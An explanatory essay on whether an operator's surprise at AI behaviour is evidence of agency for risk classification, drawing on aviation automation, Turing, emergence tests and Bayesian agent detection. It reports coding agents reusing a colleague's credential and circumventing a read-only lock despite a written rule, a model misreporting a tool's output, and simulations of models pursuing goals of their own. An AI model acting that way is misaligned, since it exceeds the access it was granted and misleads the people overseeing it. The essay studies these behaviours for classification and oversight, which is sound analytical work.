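# Should operator surprise count as evidence of agency in AI risk classification?

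## What is operator surprise, and what would it be used to classify?

Operator surprise is a mismatch between what an AI system did and what the person or organisation running it expected it to do. People who see such a mismatch often say that the system acted on its own. They may mean only that nobody was watching, but they often mean that the system has agency, the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on their effects. That claim matters to regulators and the safety teams of AI companies because they do risk classification, sorting systems into legal or safety categories that carry different duties. If surprise were good evidence of agency, and agency were a good reason for stricter duties, an operator's surprise could help decide which category a system belongs in.

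Suppose a software engineer tells a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code) to fix a failing test. The test needs a database that the agent doesn't have permission to open. The agent searches the project folder, finds a colleague's login credential in a configuration file and logs in with it. It then reports that the test now passes, and the engineer is surprised.

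Lim and Neo (2026) measured something close to this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model simulate the user and the computer from there. The agent had to publish a code change, but its own credential failed, and a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of its 100 sessions. The rate might have been higher if the agent had found the credential every time, but in some sessions it never ran a command that would have revealed it. In one run, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro switched accounts after writing that doing so "might be risky".

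The engineer's surprise may reflect something about the agent, which pursued a passing test beyond limits that most people would have respected. It may also reflect something about the engineer, who never mentioned other people's credentials, or a fault in the workplace. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), which draws on field observations of coding agents, lists six recurring weaknesses in how organisations set them up. One is that an agent can read or reuse credentials broader or longer-lived than its task requires. If the fault lies there, the surprising thing is that the agent had access to the credentials file.

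### Operators, agency and autonomy

The operator is whoever puts the system to work and is responsible for supervising it, while the developer is whoever built it. One company can be both, but the two roles come with different knowledge. A developer may have seen in testing the same behaviour that later surprises an operator.

Legal texts do not always use the words this way. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The engineer most closely matches the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority, and the developer is close to the provider. The fit is loose because the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist running a coding agent at home can therefore be surprised by it without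 being a deployer.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from agency, though writers often treat the two as synonyms. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action so that the definition can cover machines. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching, so it has low agency but high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before it goes on has more agency and less autonomy.

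One could object that taking tools away shrinks what a system can reach and leaves its capacity to pursue goals untouched. The objection has some force, but the distinction does not hang on the calculator. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reach a similar place by another road. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
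- having goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- deciding
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from feedback
- autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control

On this account, autonomy is one part of agency, and a system can have much of it but little of the rest. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty may run all day unsupervised, but it is still a modest agent.

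This distinction matters for surprise because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can change without changing the model or its tools. If the engineer's coding tool had asked permission before logging in as someone else, the engineer would have seen an odd request and refused it. Without that approval step, the same model logs in, and the engineer is astonished to find out afterward. People's surprise when a system "acts on its own" therefore comes partly from how rarely the system asked for their approval.

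### Surprise as a relation

No event is surprising by itself. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise used in the study of the brain and behaviour, and all 18 depend on what the observer believed beforehand as well as on what happened. A simple and widely used one is Shannon surprise, or surprisal. It takes the probability *p* that the observer gave to the event before it occurred:

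surprise = −log₂ *p*

With a base-2 logarithm, surprise is measured in bits. An event the observer thought was certain scores 0 bits, heads on a fair coin scores 1, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

Suppose two operators, Ruth and Omar, watch the same session. Ruth has run coding agents for a year and has read many of their logs. Before the session, she would have put the chance that the agent uses a credential it happens to find at 0.2. Omar, who is new to the work, would have put it at 0.001. When the agent logs in as the colleague, Ruth's surprise is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits, a little more than for seeing two heads in a row. Omar's is −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits, roughly the same as for ten heads in a row. The model, instruction, file and action are the same in both cases, so the 7.6-bit gap comes entirely from the operators.

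Even for a single observer, a high score in bits doesn't always mean that the observer is astonished. If an operator asks a program for a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, every possible answer has a probability of 0.001 and scores the same 10 bits as Omar's observation, but none would astonish anyone. Some of the other definitions of surprise that Modirshanechi and colleagues review capture this difference. For example, "information gain" surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Omar's observation scores higher on this measure because it changes how he thinks about coding agents, while the random number changes no beliefs.

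Surprising an operator is also different from exceeding authorisation. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the prompt did not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. This definition does not depend on anyone's expectations. An operator can half expect an unauthorised action, as Ruth did, or be amazed by an authorised one, such as a clever repair that nobody on the team had thought of.

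Agency may depend on the observer too, since observers have to attribute it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system counts as an agent only relative to prior commitments about four things: where its boundary runs, whether it is the source of its own actions, whether it has a meaningful goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting to that goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees, and an observer needs some further principle to reject that description. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work. If the argument is right, agency and surprise are both relative, but to different things. Ruth and Omar could agree on all four commitments, and their surprise would still differ by 7.6 bits.

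### Five causes of surprise

The same score can have different causes. One is **random output**. Language models usually write by choosing each next piece of text at random from a weighted list, so the same instruction can lead to different sessions. An engineer who has watched an agent repair a test correctly nine times may see it go wrong on the tenth only because the random choices were different.

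Sometimes the behaviour follows **a rule that the operator did not know**. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model). Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Korean or Arabic to messages written entirely in English. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity in five such conversations and found that the model represented a presumed native language for the user long before it wrote a word of that language. The seemingly erratic replies followed a pattern in which the model inferred the user's native language and then answered in it. These five conversations, all picked because the switch had occurred, cannot show how often this explanation holds, but they show that an operator can call a behaviour unpredictable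 simply because nobody has yet worked it out.

A surprise can also come from a fault. In another test that Anthropic describes, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematical problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers at first suspected deliberate deception. When they traced the computation, they found that one mechanism carried the tool's result while a competing one carried an answer the model had worked out before it called the tool. The second mechanism determined what the model reported. However, internal activity just after the false report matched concepts of deception, and Anthropic concluded that the model then recognised its statement as misleading, although no intention to mislead had produced it.

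The credential case most resembles **unexpected means**, where a model pursues the operator's goal in a surprising way. Lim and Neo call this overeagerness and contrast it with scheming, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. Some overeagerness is likely whenever people delegate. Chai and Railton point out that people mostly set the end goal of present systems and leave the sub-goals and the plan to the machine, because they cannot specify every step in advance. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, interpreted that summer's security incidents similarly, as models absorbed in their assigned tasks.

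Operator surprise can depend on the instructions as well as the agent. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of tasks that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and 0.0% with it, so operators who don't state limits will evidently be surprised more often. Stating limits is not always enough, though. Lim and Neo gave agents a file that they needed to edit but that was marked read-only, and the three models took steps to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a written rule against doing so, two of the models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 sessions.

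The remaining cause is **an unexpected end**, which is behaviour directed at a goal that the operator did not set. The coding agent would be an example if it used the colleague's credential to open an account unrelated to the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which some models pursued a motivation of their own against their instructions. A log entry showing that the agent signed in as the colleague is consistent with both an unexpected end and unexpected means, and the operator's surprise does not distinguish between them.

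### Four jobs in a rule

Rule-makers could use unpredictability in four ways. The same four uses apply to rival criteria, such as whether a system sets its own goals, modifies itself or acquires resources. An argument for one use need not support the others. The rules in the table are invented.

| Job | Invented rule | Effect on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define a category | The law on "AI agents" covers any system whose operator cannot forecast its actions from its instructions. | The law applies to it, but not to a program that only tidies the layout of code. |
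| Set a risk tier | A system that surprises its operators three times in a year moves up one tier and needs an outside audit. | It stays in the same legal category, but its developer takes on heavier duties. |
| Limit permitted use | No hospital may let a system set drug doses unless its behaviour stays within forecast limits. | It may go on repairing tests, but it may not control an infusion pump. |
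| Trigger a review | An operator who sees a system depart from its documented baseline must report the event within three days. | Someone investigates the login, and the agent keeps its present classification meanwhile. |

A documented baseline is a statement, written before a system is used, of what the system should do. Without one, an investigator has only the operator's memory of what seemed likely.

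These rules apply to different things. Surprise is one observer's reaction to one event. A category or tier applies to a system, so it affects everyone who runs that system, including Ruth, who expected the login. A limit on use applies to a setting and can take effect before anything surprising has happened there. A review trigger applies to the event and leaves the classification open until somebody has looked for the cause.

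Surprisal does not measure the severity of harm, which the AI Act combines with the probability of harm to define risk. A clever, harmless repair and a stolen login can both score 10 bits. Some engineering proposals therefore pair surprise with another measure. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), on safety requirements for AI agents, pairs it with "regret", which compares the action taken with a better alternative. It calls for monitoring without a halt when surprise is high and regret is low, and for immediate escalation only when both are high.

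Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that predicts a system's behaviour, measures how far the system departs from that prediction, and checks the system's data, hardware and model for an explanation before adjusting its estimate of risk. They support the design with proofs under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, not with a record of use. Because the observer is a statistical model instead of a person, Ruth's session and Omar's would get the same score, but that score would depend on the predictions the monitor's designers had trained it to make.

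## When does surprising behaviour show that a system is pursuing a goal?

The mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of machines in general, their orders account for everything they do, so any behaviour the orders don't account for seems to come from the machine itself. Most later attempts to infer a mind, or at least some independence, from surprising behaviour start from this idea.

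Alan Turing (1950) replied to a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", by saying that machines surprised him frequently. He mostly blamed himself, because he either didn't calculate what to expect or calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, then forget the assumption by the end of the experiment. His experience shows that machines can surprise people, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that surprise reveals a goal, because the wiring determined the voltage and the surprise came from his mistaken assumption.

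Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and the machine deserved no credit. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the event comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". This puts people and machines on an equal footing, but it also includes books, which can surprise a reader without pursuing a goal. Turing also thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. But an engineer may write every line of a program and still not know what it will do.

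In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. He wanted to show that people can fail to find the laws behind a behaviour even when those laws exist. The program is also about as unpredictable to an outsider as a machine can be, yet it is hard to identify a goal it could be pursuing.

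### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), made a formal test out of Lovelace's remark. They disliked Turing's own test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because it encourages tricksters. The programmers of a successful chatbot know perfectly well how they fooled the judges. Their alternative therefore depends on what the designer knows. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the conditions. An artificial agent passes if and only if:

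- it produces some output
- the output comes from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it

This is much stricter than operator surprise. The second condition rules out one-off faults. The third would have ruled out Turing's voltages, which he could have explained as soon as he checked them. That condition also concerns the designer, but the engineer whose coding agent borrowed a colleague's login is only an operator. Her failure to explain the login is weak evidence of whether the developer could.

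Riedl reports the objection that nothing can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system can also explain its output, given enough time. If the system learns, they can work out what data it must have learned from. This objection was easier to make in 2014 than it is now, when developers often cannot say why a language model wrote a particular sentence. Yet Anthropic's researchers explained the false report of 491 and the replies in unexpected languages after tracing the model's internal activity. Nearly any paragraph from a language model would pass if the designer had only an afternoon to explain it, but perhaps none would if the designer had unlimited time. The result also depends on how advanced the designer's science is. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), on AI-generated art, restates the third condition without allowing a stand-in for the designer,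 so the result depends on one person's understanding.

Riedl's replacement test drops the explanation requirement. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and a set of constraints, and a referee vetoes any combination that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. One of his examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator keeps adding constraints until the system fails. The test still involves some surprise, because a sceptical evaluator picks constraints she expects the system to miss. But the system passes by repeatedly meeting difficult constraints as they change, which is more relevant to agency than her surprise is. Because the evaluator sets the constraints, a pass cannot show that the system has goals of its own.

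### Surprise as a test of emergence

Artificial life researchers, who build populations of simple simulated creatures and watch what they do together, have used surprise differently. By the late 1990s they were calling many unexpected results "emergent". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed three conditions for the label. First, a designer has built the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who knows the full design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language. Third, the causal link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to that observer, who is therefore surprised.

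One of Ronald and colleagues' cases is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that continues indefinitely. Ronald and colleagues knew the rules but were still surprised, and they diagnosed emergence. The rules determine every move and include nothing about a highway, even though the highway looks like a project.

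Ronald and colleagues' other cases show how much the label "emergent" depends on the observer. In a simulation from 1987, birds that follow three steering rules part around an obstacle and flow back together. At the time, this counted as a clear case of emergence. Twelve years later, Ronald and colleagues thought one could deny it the label because computer graphics had made the technique so familiar, even though the birds' rules had not changed. The researcher Luc Steels had also called a robot's wall-following emergent, but they refused it the label because anyone who knew that the robot combined obstacle avoidance with wall seeking could easily deduce the result. A legal category defined by surprise would lose members as people got used to them.

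Ronald and colleagues identified part of the remedy, a documented baseline. They wrote that an experimenter who thinks of emergence as a departure from her own model of a system would want to document her expectations beforehand.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the test to engineering. They imagine a mail cart that follows painted lines, from which the buyer wants no surprises, and a rubbish-collecting robot whose control system was produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The robot clears 72% of the rubbish in tests. Its designer cannot fully explain its strange paths across the floor, yet it performs for the buyer as it did in the tests. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning surprise within well-defined bounds, and distinguish it from "surprising surprise", in which somebody is completely taken aback.

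They proposed that any technology diagnosed as emergent should have its testing stringently reviewed before a company puts it into production. This uses unpredictability as a review trigger, one of the four roles it can have in a rule, and requires no view about agency. Engineers who evolve a robot have only their tests to establish the limits of its behaviour, without the theory that engineers have when they build a mail cart.

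### Unpredictability on the autonomy ladder

Some classifications treat unpredictability as a step towards independence. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses two scales. The first, "automation", runs from a machine that offers suggestions to one that acts without informing anybody, which is close to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. The second, "technical autonomy", combines four questions: whether a user can trace how the machine gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the machine learns, and whether it can draw on new sources of data or other systems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adapts the second scale for general-purpose AI and adds a sixth level.

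| Level | Simmler and Frischknecht | Gipiškis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same input, same output, every step traceable | The same |
| 2 | Same output, but the steps are hidden | The same |
| 3 | Output can vary, steps hidden | Output can vary, steps visible |
| 4 | Also learns from experience | Also learns during operation |
| 5 | Also open to new data and other systems | Also cooperates with people or other systems |
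| 6 | None | Also modifies or copies itself |

Simmler and Frischknecht write that the common application at level 3 is a chance factor deliberately added to vary the output. A program that picks a restaurant with a hidden random number generator can therefore reach level 3, while a chess program that beats every human player but always plays the same move in the same position stays at level 2. As a ranking of agency, the levels put these two programs in the wrong order.

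Simmler and Frischknecht wanted to capture how people perceive machines, not to rank agency in that sense. They observe that "we tend to call something 'autonomous' if it appears untraceable". That is probably true, and it explains why surprised operators talk as they do. Traceability also matters because somebody may have to reconstruct an accident. Both are reasons to watch a machine more closely, and they apply to the restaurant picker too if its choices ever have important consequences.

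Gipiškis and colleagues write that systems at higher levels of their ladder pose all the risks of lower ones and more. Their examples include specification gaming (meeting a target as literally stated but not its purpose) in adaptable systems, deceptive behaviour in cooperative ones, and escape from a test environment in systems that modify or copy themselves. None of these examples begins at level 3, so the ladder gives regulators no particular reason to fear variable output by itself.

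### If the instructions did not fix the act

These writers' claims can be combined into a fairly strong argument that surprise alone proves agency, though none of them makes that argument. The engineer told her coding agent to fix a failing test. Her instruction left open whether the agent would report the missing permission, ask for access, write a stand-in for the database or borrow the colleague's credential. It borrowed the credential. Something in the system therefore selected that act, and a system that selects its own acts is an agent.

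The argument is right that if her instruction really left the choice open, the decision to log in was not entirely hers, and anyone who later assigns blame should take that into account.

An engineer's surprise at what an agent did does not show that her instructions left the action undetermined. Turing's circuits and Langton's ant surprised people who had every fact they needed but had not worked out the consequences. Similarly, a long prompt and a long configuration file can easily determine what an agent will do without the engineer noticing.

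Second, agency requires a system to select an act for its effects, and a system can select an act without doing so. A die selects a number, and a worn relay selects which lamp lights up. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in good order produces a false statement. Both can amaze an operator, and neither requires the machine to have a goal. A language model's writing also involves random choices, so the engineer might run the same session again and get a polite request for access instead.

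### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

A strong chess program is surprising in a different way from a die. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on a given turn but could predict that it would try to win. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, which describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" and contrasts this with the noise of a random number generator.

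Suppose a spectator watches a strong program play an amateur and predicts each of the program's moves with a probability of 1 in 8. Each move then has a surprisal of 3 bits, which adds up to 120 bits over 40 moves. If the spectator also gave the program a 99% chance of winning, its win has a surprisal of only about 0.01 bits. Someone who measured only the surprisal of the moves would conclude that the program was erratic.

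But a predictable outcome alone doesn't show that a system is pursuing a goal. The total of a thousand dice is nearly always within 200 of 3,500, even though each roll is unpredictable. A system pursuing a goal differs in how it responds to interference. If fifty of the dice are replaced with ones that always land on 1, the expected total drops by 125, because the other dice don't make up for the loss. If the chess program starts the game without one of its knights, it will play quite different moves and usually still beat the amateur.

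Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a system smarter than any person. It argues that anyone who could predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person. It is doubtful that predicting the system requires matching its intelligence, since a person of ordinary ability could do so by running a copy of it. Even if the proof holds, it shows only that such a system would be unpredictable, so an operator who has been surprised can't use it to infer that the system is intelligent.

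Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The operators Ruth and Omar had different levels of experience, and their surprise at the same login differed by 7.6 bits. Yampolskiy also quotes a case that weakens the heuristic, in which a system is less competent than people overall but may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly.

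### Comparing an agent model with a device model

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the chess spectator's way of thinking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting the system from its construction and the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it falls in a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating when it is cold", is about as simple as the intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature". For a program that plays Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts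 a good deal.

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They set up two families of models. A device model gives the probability of each action as a reaction to what the system has just met. An agent model supposes that the system has some goal, works out the best actions for reaching it, and allows for a certain rate of mistakes. Each family then assigns a probability to the whole path that the system took, averaged over all the reaction rules or all the goals in the family. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

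P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models could respond to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move. The agent models could have any one balloon as a goal. The table gives the surprisal of each path under both families of models, converted to bits. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

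| Path | Device models | Agent models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device (92%) |

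The classification depends on the difference between the two columns, not on how large the scores are. The random path was the most surprising of the six under either description, but it came out as probably a device. Both families did slightly worse on it than blind guessing, which takes 2 bits a step with four directions to choose from, or 200 bits in all. The straight run to the magenta balloon had the lowest score in the table and came out as an agent.

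The detour shows that an agent can pursue its goal inefficiently. The triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent models still predicted its path better than simple reaction rules did, because hardly any of those rules would have taken it to a balloon that was so hard to reach. The wall-following path shows how easily people can mistake a simple reaction for the pursuit of a goal. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts that path far better than any of the four goals, though an observer may want to say that the triangle is trying to avoid walls.

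The method can only find goals that someone has listed. When Orseau and colleagues scored the switching path using agent models that had to keep a single goal, they got 133 bits, worse than the device models' 93. The path looked like an agent's only after they allowed the goal to change. The list of possible goals is short for a grid with four balloons but not for a company's computer network.

Applying this to the coding agent raises a bigger difficulty. Everyone already agrees that it pursues goals, because the engineer gave it one, so she would learn nothing new from classifying it as an agent. She needs to compare two agent models, one in which the goal is a passing test and one in which it is something else, but a single login is consistent with both.

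### Changing what the actions do

One way to separate the two is to interfere, as with the missing knight. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of an agent on this idea in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions in each situation, once its actions began to have different effects. They use this definition to derive a procedure for finding agents from data, whereas modellers usually assume where the agents are.

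Changing the rules of chess can help show whether a program that makes surprising moves is pursuing a win. Suppose bishops moved as knights do. A program that searches ahead, once given the new rules, will play differently and still tend to win. A program that plays from a stored list of moves will keep following the list, even if those moves were brilliant and unexpected under the old rules.

A system can change what it does without changing its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A short script may contain the line "if the first login fails, try the second". When the first login is blocked, the script tries the second, but it is still following the rule a programmer chose. Watching a system get around one obstacle is therefore weaker evidence that it is pursuing a goal than seeing it find new routes when the effects of its actions have changed in ways nobody wrote a rule for.

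Getting around obstacles also doesn't show whose goal a system is pursuing. In Lim and Neo's experiments, the coding agents that got around the read-only lock were still trying to make the edit the user had asked for. To find an unexpected goal, an investigator has to look for a result that keeps recurring when the assigned task gives the system no reason to produce it.

### An illustrative calculation

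Bayes' rule measures the strength of each kind of evidence. In an invented example, a coding agent pursues an unexpected goal in 50 of 1,000 sessions. Operators are surprised in 40% of those 50 sessions and in 20% of the other 950, so surprise is twice as likely when the agent is pursuing an unexpected goal.

The investigators then rerun each surprising session several times with different obstacles, removing the colleague's credential, then closing the next route the agent finds. In some cases the agent takes a different path every time but always finishes by opening a new database account that nobody asked for and the test does not need. This convergence occurs in 60% of the surprising sessions where the agent has an unexpected goal and in 2% of those where it does not, so it is 30 times as likely when the agent has such a goal.

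| Sessions | Unexpected end | No unexpected end | Share with an unexpected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Operator surprised | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| Surprised, and varied acts converge on one end | 12 | 3.8 | 76% |

Surprise raises the probability that the system is pursuing a goal from 5% to about 9.5%, and convergence then raises it to about 76%. Without the surprise, convergence would have raised it to about 61%, assuming convergence was still 30 times more likely if the system was pursuing a goal than if it was not. Most of the increase comes from this factor of 30, which is high because few other explanations predict the same convergence. Random choices would not keep leading to a new account, though a fixed habit might until somebody blocked one of its steps.

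The result also depends on the prior. If the prior is 1%, surprise raises the probability to 2%, and both pieces of evidence together raise it to only 38%.

The strength of evidence for a goal depends on how much more probable the goal makes the behaviour, not on how surprised the operator was. Suppose an act has a probability of 0.002 if the agent has an unexpected goal and 0.001 if it has none. Its surprisal, which measures how improbable it was overall, is about 10 bits. But the act is only twice as likely if the agent has such a goal, so it raises the probability of one from 5% to 9.5%, as before.

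Multiplying 2 by 30 is valid only if the factor of 30 still holds among sessions that have already surprised someone. If the convergence itself surprised the operator, the calculation counts one observation twice. Three changed obstacles would justify the factor of 30 if each were an independent test in which the same result was about 3.1 times more likely with an unexpected goal than without one. Three versions of the same obstacle would justify a much smaller factor.

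The table also contains 30 sessions in which the agent pursued an unexpected goal but its behaviour surprised nobody. An investigator who examines only the surprising sessions will never rerun these 30.

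## How far can operators' expectations be trusted?

A rule that relied on operator surprise would be vulnerable to two kinds of operator error. Operators may be surprised by a system that behaved exactly as it always does, or they may miss something that should have surprised them. Some of the best evidence on both errors comes from decades of research on how airline pilots lose track of cockpit automation.

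### Pilots surprised by fixed rules

A flight management system is a cockpit computer that can steer an aircraft along a route and height profile that the pilots enter. It follows rules that its programmers fixed in advance. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire about the system to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average.

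Of the 104 pilots who had never flown a highly automated aircraft before, 72% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, compared with 42% of the 19 who had. More of the newcomers also agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand (54%, compared with 11% of the others). The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the second group was small and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. But both groups flew the same type of aircraft, so the difference in surprise probably came mostly from the pilots.

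The pilots also described what had surprised them. In 28 reports, the system had changed its own settings without a command. Another 54 reports concerned entries the computer had rejected because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. In one incident, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to rejoin the planned path. The computer was still using the old cruise altitude, but a passenger in the cockpit might have said that it had refused to descend and then changed its mind.

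### How mode confusion develops

Many of these surprises involve mode confusion. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with a given input, so the same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height in a typical airliner. They also found that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

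Sarter and Woods trace the process in the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the crew had entered earlier, which put the automation into a mode for levelling off.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Usually he would also have had to pull a knob to begin an "open descent", but in the levelling-off mode the selection alone was enough.
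3. In open descent, the engines went to idle, and the automation controlled the aircraft's speed by raising or lowering its nose. It ignored any altitude limits in the programmed plan.
4. Without engine power, the automation could hold the chosen speed only by descending very fast.
5. The crew, who probably did not expect a new mode, missed the indication on the display. They discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

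The pilot's expectations are inferred from the sequence of events, but the automation's behaviour is known. It followed its rules throughout and was holding a speed the pilot had chosen.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use "automation surprise" for cases where automation surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. These surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of the automation, and the automation gives little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The first condition concerns the automation's autonomy, and the other two concern what the crew knows. None of them requires the automation to have a goal that the crew did not set.

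Crews seldom discover the problem from the displays. According to Woods and Sarter, they usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off. Operators can therefore be surprised well after the system first departs from their expectations. The engineer whose coding agent used a colleague's login might be surprised only when the colleague complains a week later, and her surprise would be little help to an investigator deciding which step to examine.

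### When pilots should have been surprised

Pilots can also be surprised too rarely. Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a 60-minute simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training.

Before take-off, each of the 20 pilots explained how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered. If nobody had asked, the 16 would have gone on expecting the wrong thing without ever being surprised, since airline pilots rarely have to abandon a take-off.

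Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots looked directly at the display where the indications had vanished but took several minutes to notice, so a survey of surprises would have recorded nothing from them during that time.

The pilots, particularly the experienced ones, had more and worse problems in the simulator than the questionnaire answers had suggested. Sarter and Woods saw this as a sign of overconfidence. One participant told them, "I never knew that I did not know this." The comparison is loose, because the questionnaire and the simulator involved different groups and the simulated flight packed rare events into an hour. Still, Sarter and Woods offer a plausible explanation, which is that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and so seldom enter the situations that would expose the gaps in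 their knowledge.

### Why unpredictable things seem to have minds

Woods and Sarter quote a wry definition of a software agent as a program so obscure that its user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". *On seeing human*, a 2007 psychology paper, offers a more serious version of this idea in its theory of when people anthropomorphise, or credit nonhuman things with human motives, intentions or emotions. One of the theory's three factors is the motivation to explain and understand what other agents do. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. Drivers have nothing to explain when it starts, but when it doesn't, "you give it a mind".

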